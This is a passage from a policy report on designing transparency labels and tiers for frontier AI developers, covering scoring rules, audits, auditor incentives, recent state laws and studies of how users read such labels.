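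The indicator on disclosure has six conditions, and Tier B or higher is open only to countries whose laws require disclosure or labeling. A country with no such law would be in Tier C even if it met the other five conditions, with companies that publish transparency reports, make safety commitments and report on their progress, and regulators that issue guidance and check disclosures. A country with a disclosure law and a single company that had signed a safety commitment would meet only two conditions but would be in Tier B. Anyone who thinks that practice matters more than law will find this backwards. With gates, the designers choose which conditions are essential instead of choosing weights, and their choice can affect the result just as much.

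The World Internet Conference does not combine the 22 tiers into an overall grade. A label for developers could also omit an overall grade and give one tier for the system card and another for the safety framework, though this would make it a little harder to read.

### One point between OpenAI and Cohere

Small scoring choices can also change real rankings. In the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how openly companies document changes to their models, OpenAI has 23 points and Cohere has 22. But Abraham and Bucknall leave out two chatbot questions when scoring companies that don't run a comparable chatbot, which reduces Cohere's maximum from 37 points to 35. As a percentage of available points, Cohere leads OpenAI by 62.9 to 62.2.

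| Rule | OpenAI | Cohere | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 23 | 22 | OpenAI |
| Share of applicable points | 62.2% | 62.9% | Cohere |
| Share of all 37 points | 62.2% | 59.5% | OpenAI |

The share of applicable points is the fairest of the three, because Cohere can't disclose which model runs a chatbot it doesn't have. But the lead is smaller than the value of one point, and only one person did the scoring. Putting the two companies in different tiers would mean relying on a difference that a second scorer might reverse. Whoever sets the thresholds should look for gaps between groups of companies, and a second person should rescore any company within a point or two of a boundary.

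A gate could change the same ranking much more. Suppose a label required developers to let outsiders test their models and publish the results. Abraham and Bucknall give six of the nine companies no credit on this question because of the companies' terms of service. If the label did the same, the four highest-scoring companies would fail the gate. Only DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Meta, which scored 15, 12 and 8 points, would pass.

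That result would look absurd to most readers, although the requirement itself is reasonable. Before adopting any gate, the designers should test it on existing data to see which companies fail. If they decide to keep it anyway, they could announce it a year ahead to give companies time to rewrite their terms.

### Does the grade belong to the model or the company?

A label could reasonably grade either models or companies, since system cards cover models and safety frameworks cover companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on a letter scale. Company grades are convenient for a journalist or an investor, but a customer buys access to a particular model.

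The most informative choice is to grade each model and summarize the company with a count, such as "four of five current models in Tier 1". A single company-wide tier would be less informative. Suppose a developer's flagship model is in Tier 1, and its cheaper model, which has no system card, is in Tier 3. The average is Tier 2, which describes neither model. Using only the flagship's tier would let the company neglect the product that more people may be using. Using the lowest tier would push the company to document everything it sells, but one obscure model could then give a low tier to a company with twenty good reports. A missing safety framework could keep all of a company's models out of Tier 1, because every system card depends on the framework.

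A model's tier also needs an expiry date. DeepSeek has reused one model name for successive releases, and a one-year grade attached to that name would have covered about six of them. The tier should belong to a dated version and lapse when the company replaces or materially changes that version. If the model hasn't changed, the company could renew its tier every six months with a dated statement. A lapsed tier should be marked "expired", since a company that stops publishing would otherwise keep its old grade indefinitely.

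Company grades also go out of date quickly. Between the winter and summer editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Changes to the index may explain part of this movement, but a buyer who relied on the winter ranking in July would have had the two companies in the wrong order.

### Open models and smaller developers

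A single checklist doesn't fit open-weight models well. Questions about silent updates hardly apply to a file someone has already downloaded, and Abraham and Bucknall exclude open models that the developer doesn't also host. Other questions matter more for open-weight models, such as whether the safeguards survive further training. The scorer can mark items that don't fit as inapplicable.

The gate for lateness should be stricter for open models, since the developer can't withdraw them if a late report reveals a problem. If Tier 2 required open models to have a report on release day, B would fall to Tier 3 for releasing an open model 21 days before its report, even though the report was 90 percent complete. This would be harsh on a thorough developer, but B could avoid it by releasing the weights three weeks later.

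Perault argues that companies adapting someone else's open model can't give reliable facts about how the original developer trained it, and should have to disclose only what they know. A label could apply this principle by grading the original developer on the base model and the adapting company on its own changes.

Perault's larger argument is that disclosure rules favor big companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over far more revenue. A ProMarket contributor makes a similar point and puts the average startup's monthly operating budget at $55,000. This is a serious objection to rules that cover every AI company, but a much weaker one to a label limited to frontier developers, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations of training has far more money than the average startup.

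Some frontier developers may still be too small for the heavier duties in California and New York. A scorer that used the full checklist could put such a company in Tier 3 even if it had published everything the law requires. If the scorer ignored everything the law doesn't require, the company could reach Tier 1 with a page of contact details and supported languages. A reasonable compromise would be to drop some items for smaller companies and note this on the label. The core items would still apply to everyone, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when the developer has low revenue.

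### How many tiers, and what happens when the top one fills up?

The Future of Life Institute's scale has 13 grades for nine companies. With so many steps, a tiny change in score can move a company to a different grade, as happened to OpenAI between editions. With only two tiers, a company just below the line would look no better than one that published nothing. Three or four tiers seem about right for a dozen developers, though the choice also depends on how people read them.

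Thresholds can be absolute or relative, and *AILuminate* uses both. The limit for Excellent is 0.1 percent unsafe responses, regardless of how other systems perform. The limit for Very Good is half the reference system's rate, so it falls from 2 percent to 1 percent if a better reference lowers that rate from 4 percent to 2 percent. Relative thresholds keep systems spread across the tiers, but a company can drop a tier without changing its system. Absolute thresholds are easier to defend for a disclosure label, because readers need the same facts about a model regardless of what other developers have published.

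If tiers are based on absolute thresholds, everyone may eventually pass them. Something similar happened with the EU's energy label for household appliances, which originally ran from A to G. As products improved, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above the old top grade. It also banned the least efficient refrigerators, and after 2012 the lowest rating most shoppers could find on a new one was A+, which sounds excellent.

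The EU returned to a plain A to G scale for its energy labels under a regulation adopted in 2017, and the new labels reached shops in 2021. Regulators set the classes so that the top one would start empty or nearly empty, to leave room for improvement. Many appliances dropped several grades when the labels changed, although they used as much electricity as before. The regulation also requires a review of the scale when 30 percent of the units sold in a product group are in class A, or 50 percent are in A and B, if further technical progress is likely.

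With 12 frontier developers, a 30 percent trigger would mean reviewing the scale once four of them reached Tier 1. That would probably be too soon, because a report is complete once it contains everything readers need, whereas a refrigerator can nearly always become more efficient. If all 12 companies published complete reports on release day, the label would no longer help anyone choose between them, but it would have achieved its purpose. The better reason to raise the thresholds is that readers need new information, for example because models have acquired a capability that the checklist doesn't cover.

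When the criteria change, the label should show the year of the version used, and the operator should publish grades under both versions for one cycle. Otherwise, journalists will report that a company has become more secretive when it has published as much as before.

### Who assigns the tiers, and who can object?

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to powerful AI systems, compares three ways of assigning tiers. Developers can assign their own, which is fast but unverified. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. The proposal favors the third option, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies tiers against published evidence. Its tiers determine who may use a system and how, but the comparison applies to disclosure too. Developers would be especially poor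 judges of whether their own disclosures are complete, because they know what they meant by a vague sentence and outside readers don't.

An independent scorer will still make mistakes, so companies need a chance to reply before it publishes their grades. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score rose by nearly ten points after companies saw their drafts. The rules should separate corrections from new disclosures. If the scorer overlooked a page that a company can show was online on release day, the company should get full credit for it. If D responds to its draft grade by publishing its dangerous-capability results on day 10, the scorer should count them as published on day 10, which would move D up to Tier 2 but not to Tier 1.

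Companies will rarely complain that a grade is too high, so if only companies can appeal, grades will tend to rise. Researchers, customers and former employees should be able to object as well. The operator could publish every objection with its decision, so that readers could see whether it treated some companies more generously than others.

### A separate mark for checked claims

A label could also reward developers that let someone check their claims. Singapore's government does this for smart home devices, such as cameras and routers, with a four-level cybersecurity label introduced in 2020. For the first two levels, the manufacturer declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no universal default password, and was designed using secure practices. At the third level, an approved laboratory analyzes the device's software for known weaknesses. At the fourth, the laboratory's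 staff try to break into the device. The label lasts only as long as the manufacturer provides security updates, up to three years.

A shopper in Singapore can therefore tell from the level whether anyone other than the manufacturer has tested the device. A label for AI developers could work the same way if it reserved Tier 1 for companies whose main claims had passed an outside check. Brightwater would then have to open its test logs to reach Tier 1.

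But a single ladder would combine how much a company has published with how much of it someone has checked. A developer with a complete but unchecked report would share a tier with one that had published half as much. Tier 1 might also stay empty for years for lack of qualified auditors. Connecticut has only just begun to prepare for this kind of work. A law signed there in June 2026 sets up a pilot program for independent verification organizations, according to Papakonstantinou and colleagues.

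A separate mark next to the tier would show whether anyone had checked the company's claims. Halden's label might read "Tier 1, attack results checked", with the checker's name and the date, while Brightwater's might read "Tier 1, unchecked". The mark should name the claims that were checked. Otherwise, a company could have only its least important figures checked and display the same mark as one that had opened all its test logs.

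## What do audits add to self-reports and outside scoring?

An audit can show whether a developer's claims are true, because the auditor sees evidence the public can't, such as test logs and release records. Outside scoring costs far less and can cover every developer, but it mostly shows what a company has said. The best-documented weakness of audits arises when the company chooses and pays its own auditor.

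### One claim, checked three ways

System cards usually contain some version of the claim "we tested the model before release". Brightwater, the hypothetical company that reported 3 successful attacks out of 50 when its testers' logs showed 31, could mislead readers with this claim even without the false figure. Its staff may have tested an earlier version of the model, or finished the tests after managers had already approved the release.

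A self-report makes the claim available on release day and costs Brightwater almost nothing. Readers have only the company's word and whatever assurance they take from the legal penalties for lying, so they can't tell an honest account from a careless or false one.

An outside scorer would look for details, such as the version tested, the number of attempts and the dates, and might notice a contradiction, for example if the card describes two weeks of testing on a version that Brightwater finished three days before release. But if the account is detailed and consistent, Brightwater gets full credit. Corrie, the hypothetical company with strong safeguards and a one-page report, may have tested its model far more thoroughly and would get almost none.

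An auditor could compare the card with the logs, check the date on which managers approved the release, and ask the testers what happened. The auditor could also repeat some of the attacks, which would probably expose the false figure even if someone had altered the logs. Suppose the auditor repeats ten attacks, each with the same chance of success. At least four will succeed about 96 percent of the time if the true success rate is 62 percent (31 in 50), but only about 0.2 percent of the time if it is 6 percent, as Brightwater reported. Ten attacks can therefore be enough to tell the two rates apart, provided the auditor gets the same model that customers use.

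### Four levels of confidence

That last condition is one reason audits differ so much in what they can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit supports. The proposed audits would cover a developer's safety and security practices as well as its claims.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Resistance to deception |
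|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Low, because the auditor largely accepts the company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | Also samples of test logs, records of computing use and release decisions, and staff from several teams | Can find carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
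| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to models, training data and any decision or process, with continuous monitoring | Can find most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and computing hardware, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Designed to catch deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

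At AAL-1, Brightwater's auditor would run independent tests and might find that the safeguards fail far more often than Brightwater claims on its card. The auditor could say little about whether Brightwater ran its own tests before release. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and read its release checklist. In Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for this level, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", which is close to the claim on Brightwater's card. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch managers make the release decision. At AAL-4, the auditor would allow for the company having forged its records and would look for evidence in the hardware.

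Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers could include, for example, any company that had produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best of its time. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by the middle of 2026. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might be possible during 2027 with enough investment.

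The levels grade confidence in a finding, not how much a company publishes. An auditor could confirm at AAL-2 that Halden, the candid company, has weak safeguards. Corrie could undergo an AAL-3 audit and still publish only one page. A label that showed both measures as numbers could confuse readers, because Tier 1 is the best tier in the example label but AAL-1 is the lowest assurance level. Words such as "moderate assurance" would be clearer than "AAL-2".

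A high level doesn't mean an audit covered everything, either. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine Brightwater's flagship model while an internal model with wider permissions poses more risk. The company might relax a safety filter a week after the audit, or protect its public API well and leave the model's weights poorly guarded. Higher levels reduce these errors by covering more of the company for longer, but most remain possible at AAL-1.

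The outside testing that many system cards mention usually falls short of all this. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have, and some system cards did not name the evaluators. They count a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, among the first AAL-1 audits. Staff from several organizations in the auditing field, including METR, helped write the proposal, so some of its contributors have an interest in the growth of auditing.

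### The price of looking inside

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. By contrast, the automated scorer that Mamirov and colleagues built cost less than 6 cents per model. Expert scoring costs much more than that but doesn't require a team to spend months inside a company.

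| | Self-report | Outside scoring | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | The company has all of it, but readers see only what it publishes | Public documents and any answers the company supplies | Non-public records, models and staff, depending on the level |
| Cost | The developer's staff time | A few dollars for software, or weeks to months of expert work | About $300,000 to several million dollars |
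| Speed | Release day | Days to months | Weeks to years |
| Independence | None | Usually high, though companies that cooperate may score better | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
| Coverage | Whatever the company decides to report | Every developer, including those that refuse to take part | A few systems or companies at a time |
| Typical error | A flattering, mistaken or false account | Credit for a well-written false claim and none for good work that the company hasn't published | A sound finding about one part that readers apply to the whole company |

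Whether an audit is worth its cost depends on how often unchecked claims are wrong. Nobody has measured this systematically for frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from other industries and applies only by analogy.

### What happens when nobody checks

In December 2020, Apple's App Store began showing a privacy label for each app, in which the developer reports what data the app collects. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared these labels with the apps' code and the data the apps sent. Among apps labeled as collecting no data, about 80 percent contained at least one code library associated with tracking, and about 69 percent contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened.

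These percentages are not rates of false labels, because an app can contain a tracking library without using it, and Apple's rules let developers leave out some kinds of data. Still, most users would probably not expect an app labeled "Data Not Collected" to contact a tracking server.

Many of the errors may have been unintentional. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched twelve app developers fill in labels and interviewed them. Some misunderstood Apple's definitions or didn't know what data other companies' code collected, and some reported more than they had to. Frontier developers have lawyers and larger staffs, but they also have to interpret vague terms, such as "substantially modified". Clearer definitions would reduce such errors but wouldn't stop a company from lying.

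A mark from an outside organization can also be unreliable if the organization doesn't check enough. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4 percent of the certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 percent of the others.

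Edelman attributed the pattern to adverse selection. Sites that visitors had reason to distrust gained the most from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too weak to keep them out. A stricter seal program run by the Better Business Bureau did not show the same pattern. The comparison doesn't show that a seal made any site worse, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not measure whether sites followed TRUSTe's privacy rules. But a visitor who treated the seal as a sign of safety would have been misled.

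In a 2014 complaint, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had not done the yearly reviews it promised in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled. Its seal had looked the same whether or not anyone had recently reviewed the site, which is a good reason for a label to print the date of the last check.

An optional audit mark would be open to adverse selection, which outside scoring of every frontier developer would avoid. The companies that most need public trust might buy the shallowest audit that qualified for the mark, so the label would need to state the audit's level and scope.

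### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Even auditors with full access may not report what they see. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year randomized trial with the regulator. The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing arrangement, and the others had audits under new rules:

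- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plants did not pay them directly
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, in what the researchers called back-checks
- in the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported many plants as being just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, or fine solid pollution, while the researchers' measurements showed 59 percent. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial were more truthful under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character.

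The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution readings. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from honest reporting.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work affects what they report, but weaker evidence about which change to copy, because the new system introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The measurements were also simpler than those in an AI audit. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, whereas two skilled teams trying to break through a model's safeguards may get very different results. And the regulator could punish plants that broke a fixed limit, while most AI laws set no limit on a model's risk.

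### Which laws require audits?

Illinois is the first U.S. state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028, developers above the computing and revenue thresholds also used in California and New York must hire independent third parties to audit their compliance every year. Before the signing, CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and that violations could bring penalties of up to $3 million each.

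Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with relying only on documents and compliance measures that developers produce themselves. But the Illinois audits are narrow. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes them as audits of compliance with a safety framework that the developer writes. If Halden's framework lets it release a weakly protected model, an auditor could truthfully report that Halden had complied.

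The public will get redacted summaries of the audit reports. According to National Law Review, the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency will get the full reports, but Hunton describes those copies as summarized and redacted too. Either way, an outside scorer would have only the public summary, but could check whether it stated the audit's scope and level of assurance.

California's legislature considered two other approaches in bills introduced in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers that met the bodies' safety standards. Certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over harm caused by their models. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules. Neither approach would itself require frontier developers to be audited. The Illinois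 law was the only American statute requiring yearly third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers when it passed, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that almost everyone would be worse off if developers received a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. AB 1405 fits the lessons from Gujarat better because it would regulate auditors, although companies could still choose their own.

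At the federal level, the only commitment is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Under the accord, each developer should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

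The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. These dates appear in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which covers a December 3 meeting between the signatories and the administration's AI task force. The published milestones don't include a date for finishing an audit or publishing its results, so a company could meet all of them before an auditor had found anything.

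*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the commitment, one with a few weeks of narrow tests and the other with a thorough investigation. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from accreditation rules that favored established firms. The criticism is still correct, and AALs would address part of it by making each company state which kind of audit it had bought.

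### Are there enough auditors?

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to the Illinois audits because they would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. State Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. The audit requirement covers only a handful of companies, so the state may not need many auditors. But an accountant who can test whether a company followed its approval procedure may not know whether the biological tests behind the approval were any good.

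Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialists for subjects such as biosecurity, and that a new accreditation program train academic researchers to join audits. They also propose protecting auditors from some lawsuits, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models. These measures could increase the supply of auditors, but Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than the field can deliver would encourage auditors to work less carefully.

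The subjectivity that TechNet complains about depends partly on how precisely developers word their promises. An auditor can easily check whether a developer repeated a specified test every six months, but whether its testing was "appropriate" is a matter of opinion. Scorers could encourage companies to write frameworks that can be audited by giving less credit for vague promises.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than staffing. An AAL-2 audit costing $1 million would equal 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the laws' $500 million threshold. But there are so few companies to audit that an auditor could become financially dependent on each client. Accounting rules often treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each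 below 15 percent, out of perhaps a dozen developers in the world. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that audit firms take on other business. They also recommend public registers of conflicts, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and an oversight body that inspects the auditors.

The Gujarat trial suggests going further with AI audits. If a label's operator collected a fee from every developer and assigned the auditors, an auditing firm would not have to please a developer to get more work. Purely random assignment wouldn't be practical with so few experts, because some would have worked for the developer or own its shares. The operator could exclude those experts and draw at random from the rest. A second team could then repeat part of each audit, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

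Developers reasonably fear leaks. Model weights worth billions of dollars could leak through an auditor, and details of weaknesses in a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Company lawyers already handle similar risks during mergers, when selected outsiders read secret documents in controlled "clean rooms". AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the company's offices. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Confidentiality is therefore a better reason to control auditors' access than to refuse an audit, at least at the lower levels.

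Delay is harder to avoid. Even a short audit can take longer than the time between the last change to a model and its release. If the audit had to come first, the company might have an older version tested or rush the auditor. Auditors can study things that change more slowly, such as security and approval procedures, before the final version exists. On release day, the label could show "audit pending" and the expected date, with the result added later. An open model should have at least a short audit before release, since its developer can't recall it.

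### Scoring everything and auditing some of it

A combined scheme could score every public disclosure and use audits to check the claims that matter most. Suppose a system card contains 20 claims that an auditor could check, and the scheme's operator picks four at random. If one claim is false, the operator has a 20 percent chance of picking it. If five are false, the chance of picking at least one of them rises to 72 percent. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch a company that exaggerates throughout its report than one that tells a single important lie.

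Because a company can lie about a single important claim, as Brightwater did, an auditor should always check the core items, such as the results of dangerous-capability tests and attacks on safeguards, and choose a few of the remaining claims at random. The operator could add claims that former employees or outside researchers had challenged. Companies should not learn which claims were chosen at random until they have published the card, since otherwise they could be careful about only those claims.

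Auditing all 12 developers in the example label each year at AAL-1 would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimates. If a shortage of auditors limited the scheme to four randomly chosen companies a year, each company would have about a 30 percent chance of going three years without an audit. Requiring an audit of every company at least once every three years would prevent this. The operator should still be able to audit a company again sooner, so that no company could count on two years without an audit.

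A failed check would have to affect the grade. If an auditor found that 31 of Brightwater's 50 attacks had succeeded, the operator should remove the credit for that item, and Brightwater would drop to Tier 3 until it published a correction. The label should keep a record of the original figure for a year or two after that. An honest mistake that the company reported itself could carry a lighter penalty, since otherwise staff who discovered an error would have a reason to keep quiet.

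The audit mark would be separate from the tier, unlike in Singapore's cybersecurity labelling, which uses a single scale. The mark would show the level of assurance, the claims checked, the auditor's name and the date. Like the tier, it would expire when the company materially changed the model.

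## Do users understand such labels and act on them?

A transparency label can be accurate, audited and up to date without helping people choose between AI products. In one experiment, a letter grade did change which AI model many people picked. But people also draw conclusions that a label doesn't support, and showing that a label improved their choices is much harder than showing that it changed them. None of the experiments below graded a developer's safety disclosures, so they provide only indirect evidence about such grades.

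Suppose a teacher is choosing a chatbot for her students. A comparison website shows "Tier 1" next to Halden, the hypothetical company that published a complete report about a weakly protected model. The label helps her only if she gets through five steps:

1. She sees the tier.
2. She reads it correctly, as the top grade for publishing safety information.
3. She draws the right conclusion about safety, which is that she can find out from Halden's report how safe the model is, not that it is safe.
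4. She changes her choice, for example by opening the report and then picking another chatbot.
5. She ends up better off, because her students use a better-protected model.

If half the users who reached each step got through it, about 3 percent would get through all five. Most studies cover only one or two steps.

### Few users have seen a system card

A label is meant for people who won't read a system card, and most users of AI don't seem to know that system cards exist. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 who work on AI policy. Of the users, 29 percent knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73 percent of the builders and 68 percent of the policymakers. The users who knew of them found them less useful than the builders did.

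This evidence covers whether users have seen documents, not whether they understand labels or act on them. The researchers recruited most of the users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Its members may know more about technology than the general public, whose awareness could be even lower.

Users also wanted information about the chatbot's answer more than about the company that made the chatbot. When Smith and colleagues described a scenario in which someone asks a chatbot an everyday question, 72 percent of users chose sources as one of the three most useful features. The share who wanted to know what the system should not be used for rose from 12 to 44 percent when the question was about health.

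In a different task, the builders chose between AI models for a product. The share who picked at least one feature such as audits or documentation was 77 percent, up from 56 percent in the everyday scenario. A tier would therefore probably get more attention on a page that compares models than in a chat window, although ordinary users did not do this task.

Without a label, some users judge an AI tool's security and privacy by its popularity. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans about how they chose their AI tools. Popularity was the main factor for 14 of them, and 10 of the 14 took it as a sign of stronger security and privacy. One reasoned that tools like ChatGPT are so big that any problem he had would be everybody's problem too.

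Twenty-one interviews can't establish how common this reasoning is, but they suggest an obstacle for a new label, since a teacher who already believes that the most popular chatbot is the best protected may not look for a grade. Participants often found the companies' own security and privacy information incomplete or hard to believe and asked for independent evaluations, which gives some support to outside scoring. Doubts also made some of them less willing to use a tool for sensitive purposes after they had adopted it, so a label might affect how people use a chatbot even if it doesn't affect which one they choose.

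### How practitioners read an AI label

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, showed prototype labels to 16 interviewees to test whether people could read a label once they had noticed it. The labels looked like the EU's energy label and graded image-recognition models on properties such as energy use, accuracy and speed, but not on safety.

The 16 were unusually well informed. Eleven described themselves as AI engineers or experts, four as users and one as a beginner. They were also a friendly audience, because the researchers had recruited them through their own mailing lists and social media, and five had worked with at least one of the researchers before.

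Most interviewees liked the labels. One said it was like shopping for a washing machine, and many thought a label would help them decide faster or explain a model to a customer. But some misunderstood the labels. "Robustness" referred to a model's ability to cope with images altered to fool it, but one interviewee thought it meant that the model seldom hallucinates, or makes things up. Others couldn't tell how the separate measurements produced the overall grade, and one asked what green meant for him.

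Several interviewees didn't notice that the small icons were color-coded until they saw a second label. A tier shown alone on a product page may have the same problem, because a reader who sees only "Tier 2" can't tell whether most competitors rank above or below it.

The interviewees tended to favor having a central, independent authority issue the labels but couldn't agree on which one. One said they would trust a label more if it had a university's stamp on it. Nearly half worried that an authority could be biased or even bribed, and some preferred open scoring tools that anyone could use to check a result. These answers show only what people say they would trust. Measuring the issuer's effect would require showing different groups the same label with different issuers' names on it.

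Experiments on whether seals make people trust AI have produced mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one that found an increase in trust and another that found none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, also cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. One possible explanation it describes, from research on websites, is that a label raises trust only when a site seems less trustworthy than some threshold. If the same is true of AI, a tier would add little to people's trust in a famous chatbot and more to their trust in an unfamiliar one.

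However, more trust isn't always good. Brightwater, the hypothetical company that reported 3 successful attacks instead of 31, would benefit from a seal that made everyone more trusting. A useful label would make people trust some claims more and others less.

### Do people read a transparency grade as a safety grade?

The most serious risk is at the third step. The teacher might understand that the tier rates a company's disclosure and still assume that a company with a top grade has a safe product. None of the studies here tested this directly, but an experiment with labels on images comes close.

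Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 simulated social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half of each kind made true claims. Some participants saw no labels, while others were told that the platform labels images that might be made with AI and then saw "AI-Generated" on the AI-generated images.

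The label was about how someone had made the image, not whether the claim was true. Participants used it to judge the claim anyway.

| Post | How labels affected people's judgments |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | More accurate (about 85 percent correct with a label, 82 percent without) |
| AI image, true claim | Less accurate, because people doubted true claims |
| Photograph, false claim | Less accurate, because people believed false claims |
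| Photograph, true claim | No detectable change |

Although the labels were right about the images, they made people slightly worse overall at telling true news claims from false ones. The difference was only just statistically significant.

A transparency tier closely resembles these labels, since both cover something a scorer can check when the reader wants to know something else. Participants also appear to have taken a missing label as reassurance, since the labels made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. If a transparency label covered only a dozen frontier developers, users might also misread a missing tier as a sign that a company had something to hide or that it posed no risk. Printing "not rated" would be better than leaving a blank.

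People may have good reason to associate AI images with false claims, since the researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images. Users may likewise be right that open companies are safer on average. If so, reading the tier as a rough sign of safety would sometimes give the right answer, though it would still give the wrong one about Halden.

The wording of a label can also affect opinions about unrelated qualities. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but it led them to rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

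This is a reason to choose a dull name. If a label is headed "AI Safety Transparency" with a large A underneath, a hurried reader could easily miss the word "Transparency" and take the A as a grade for safety. "Safety reporting grade" would be clearer, and "reporting grade" might be clearer still. Colors carry a similar risk, because green suggests that it is safe to go ahead.

### Would users notice a wrong grade?

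Before the experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held group discussions with 18 people, many of whom said that seeing wrongly labeled images would make them lose confidence in the labels. Most people who saw labels in the later survey also expected users to lose trust if they learned of such errors.

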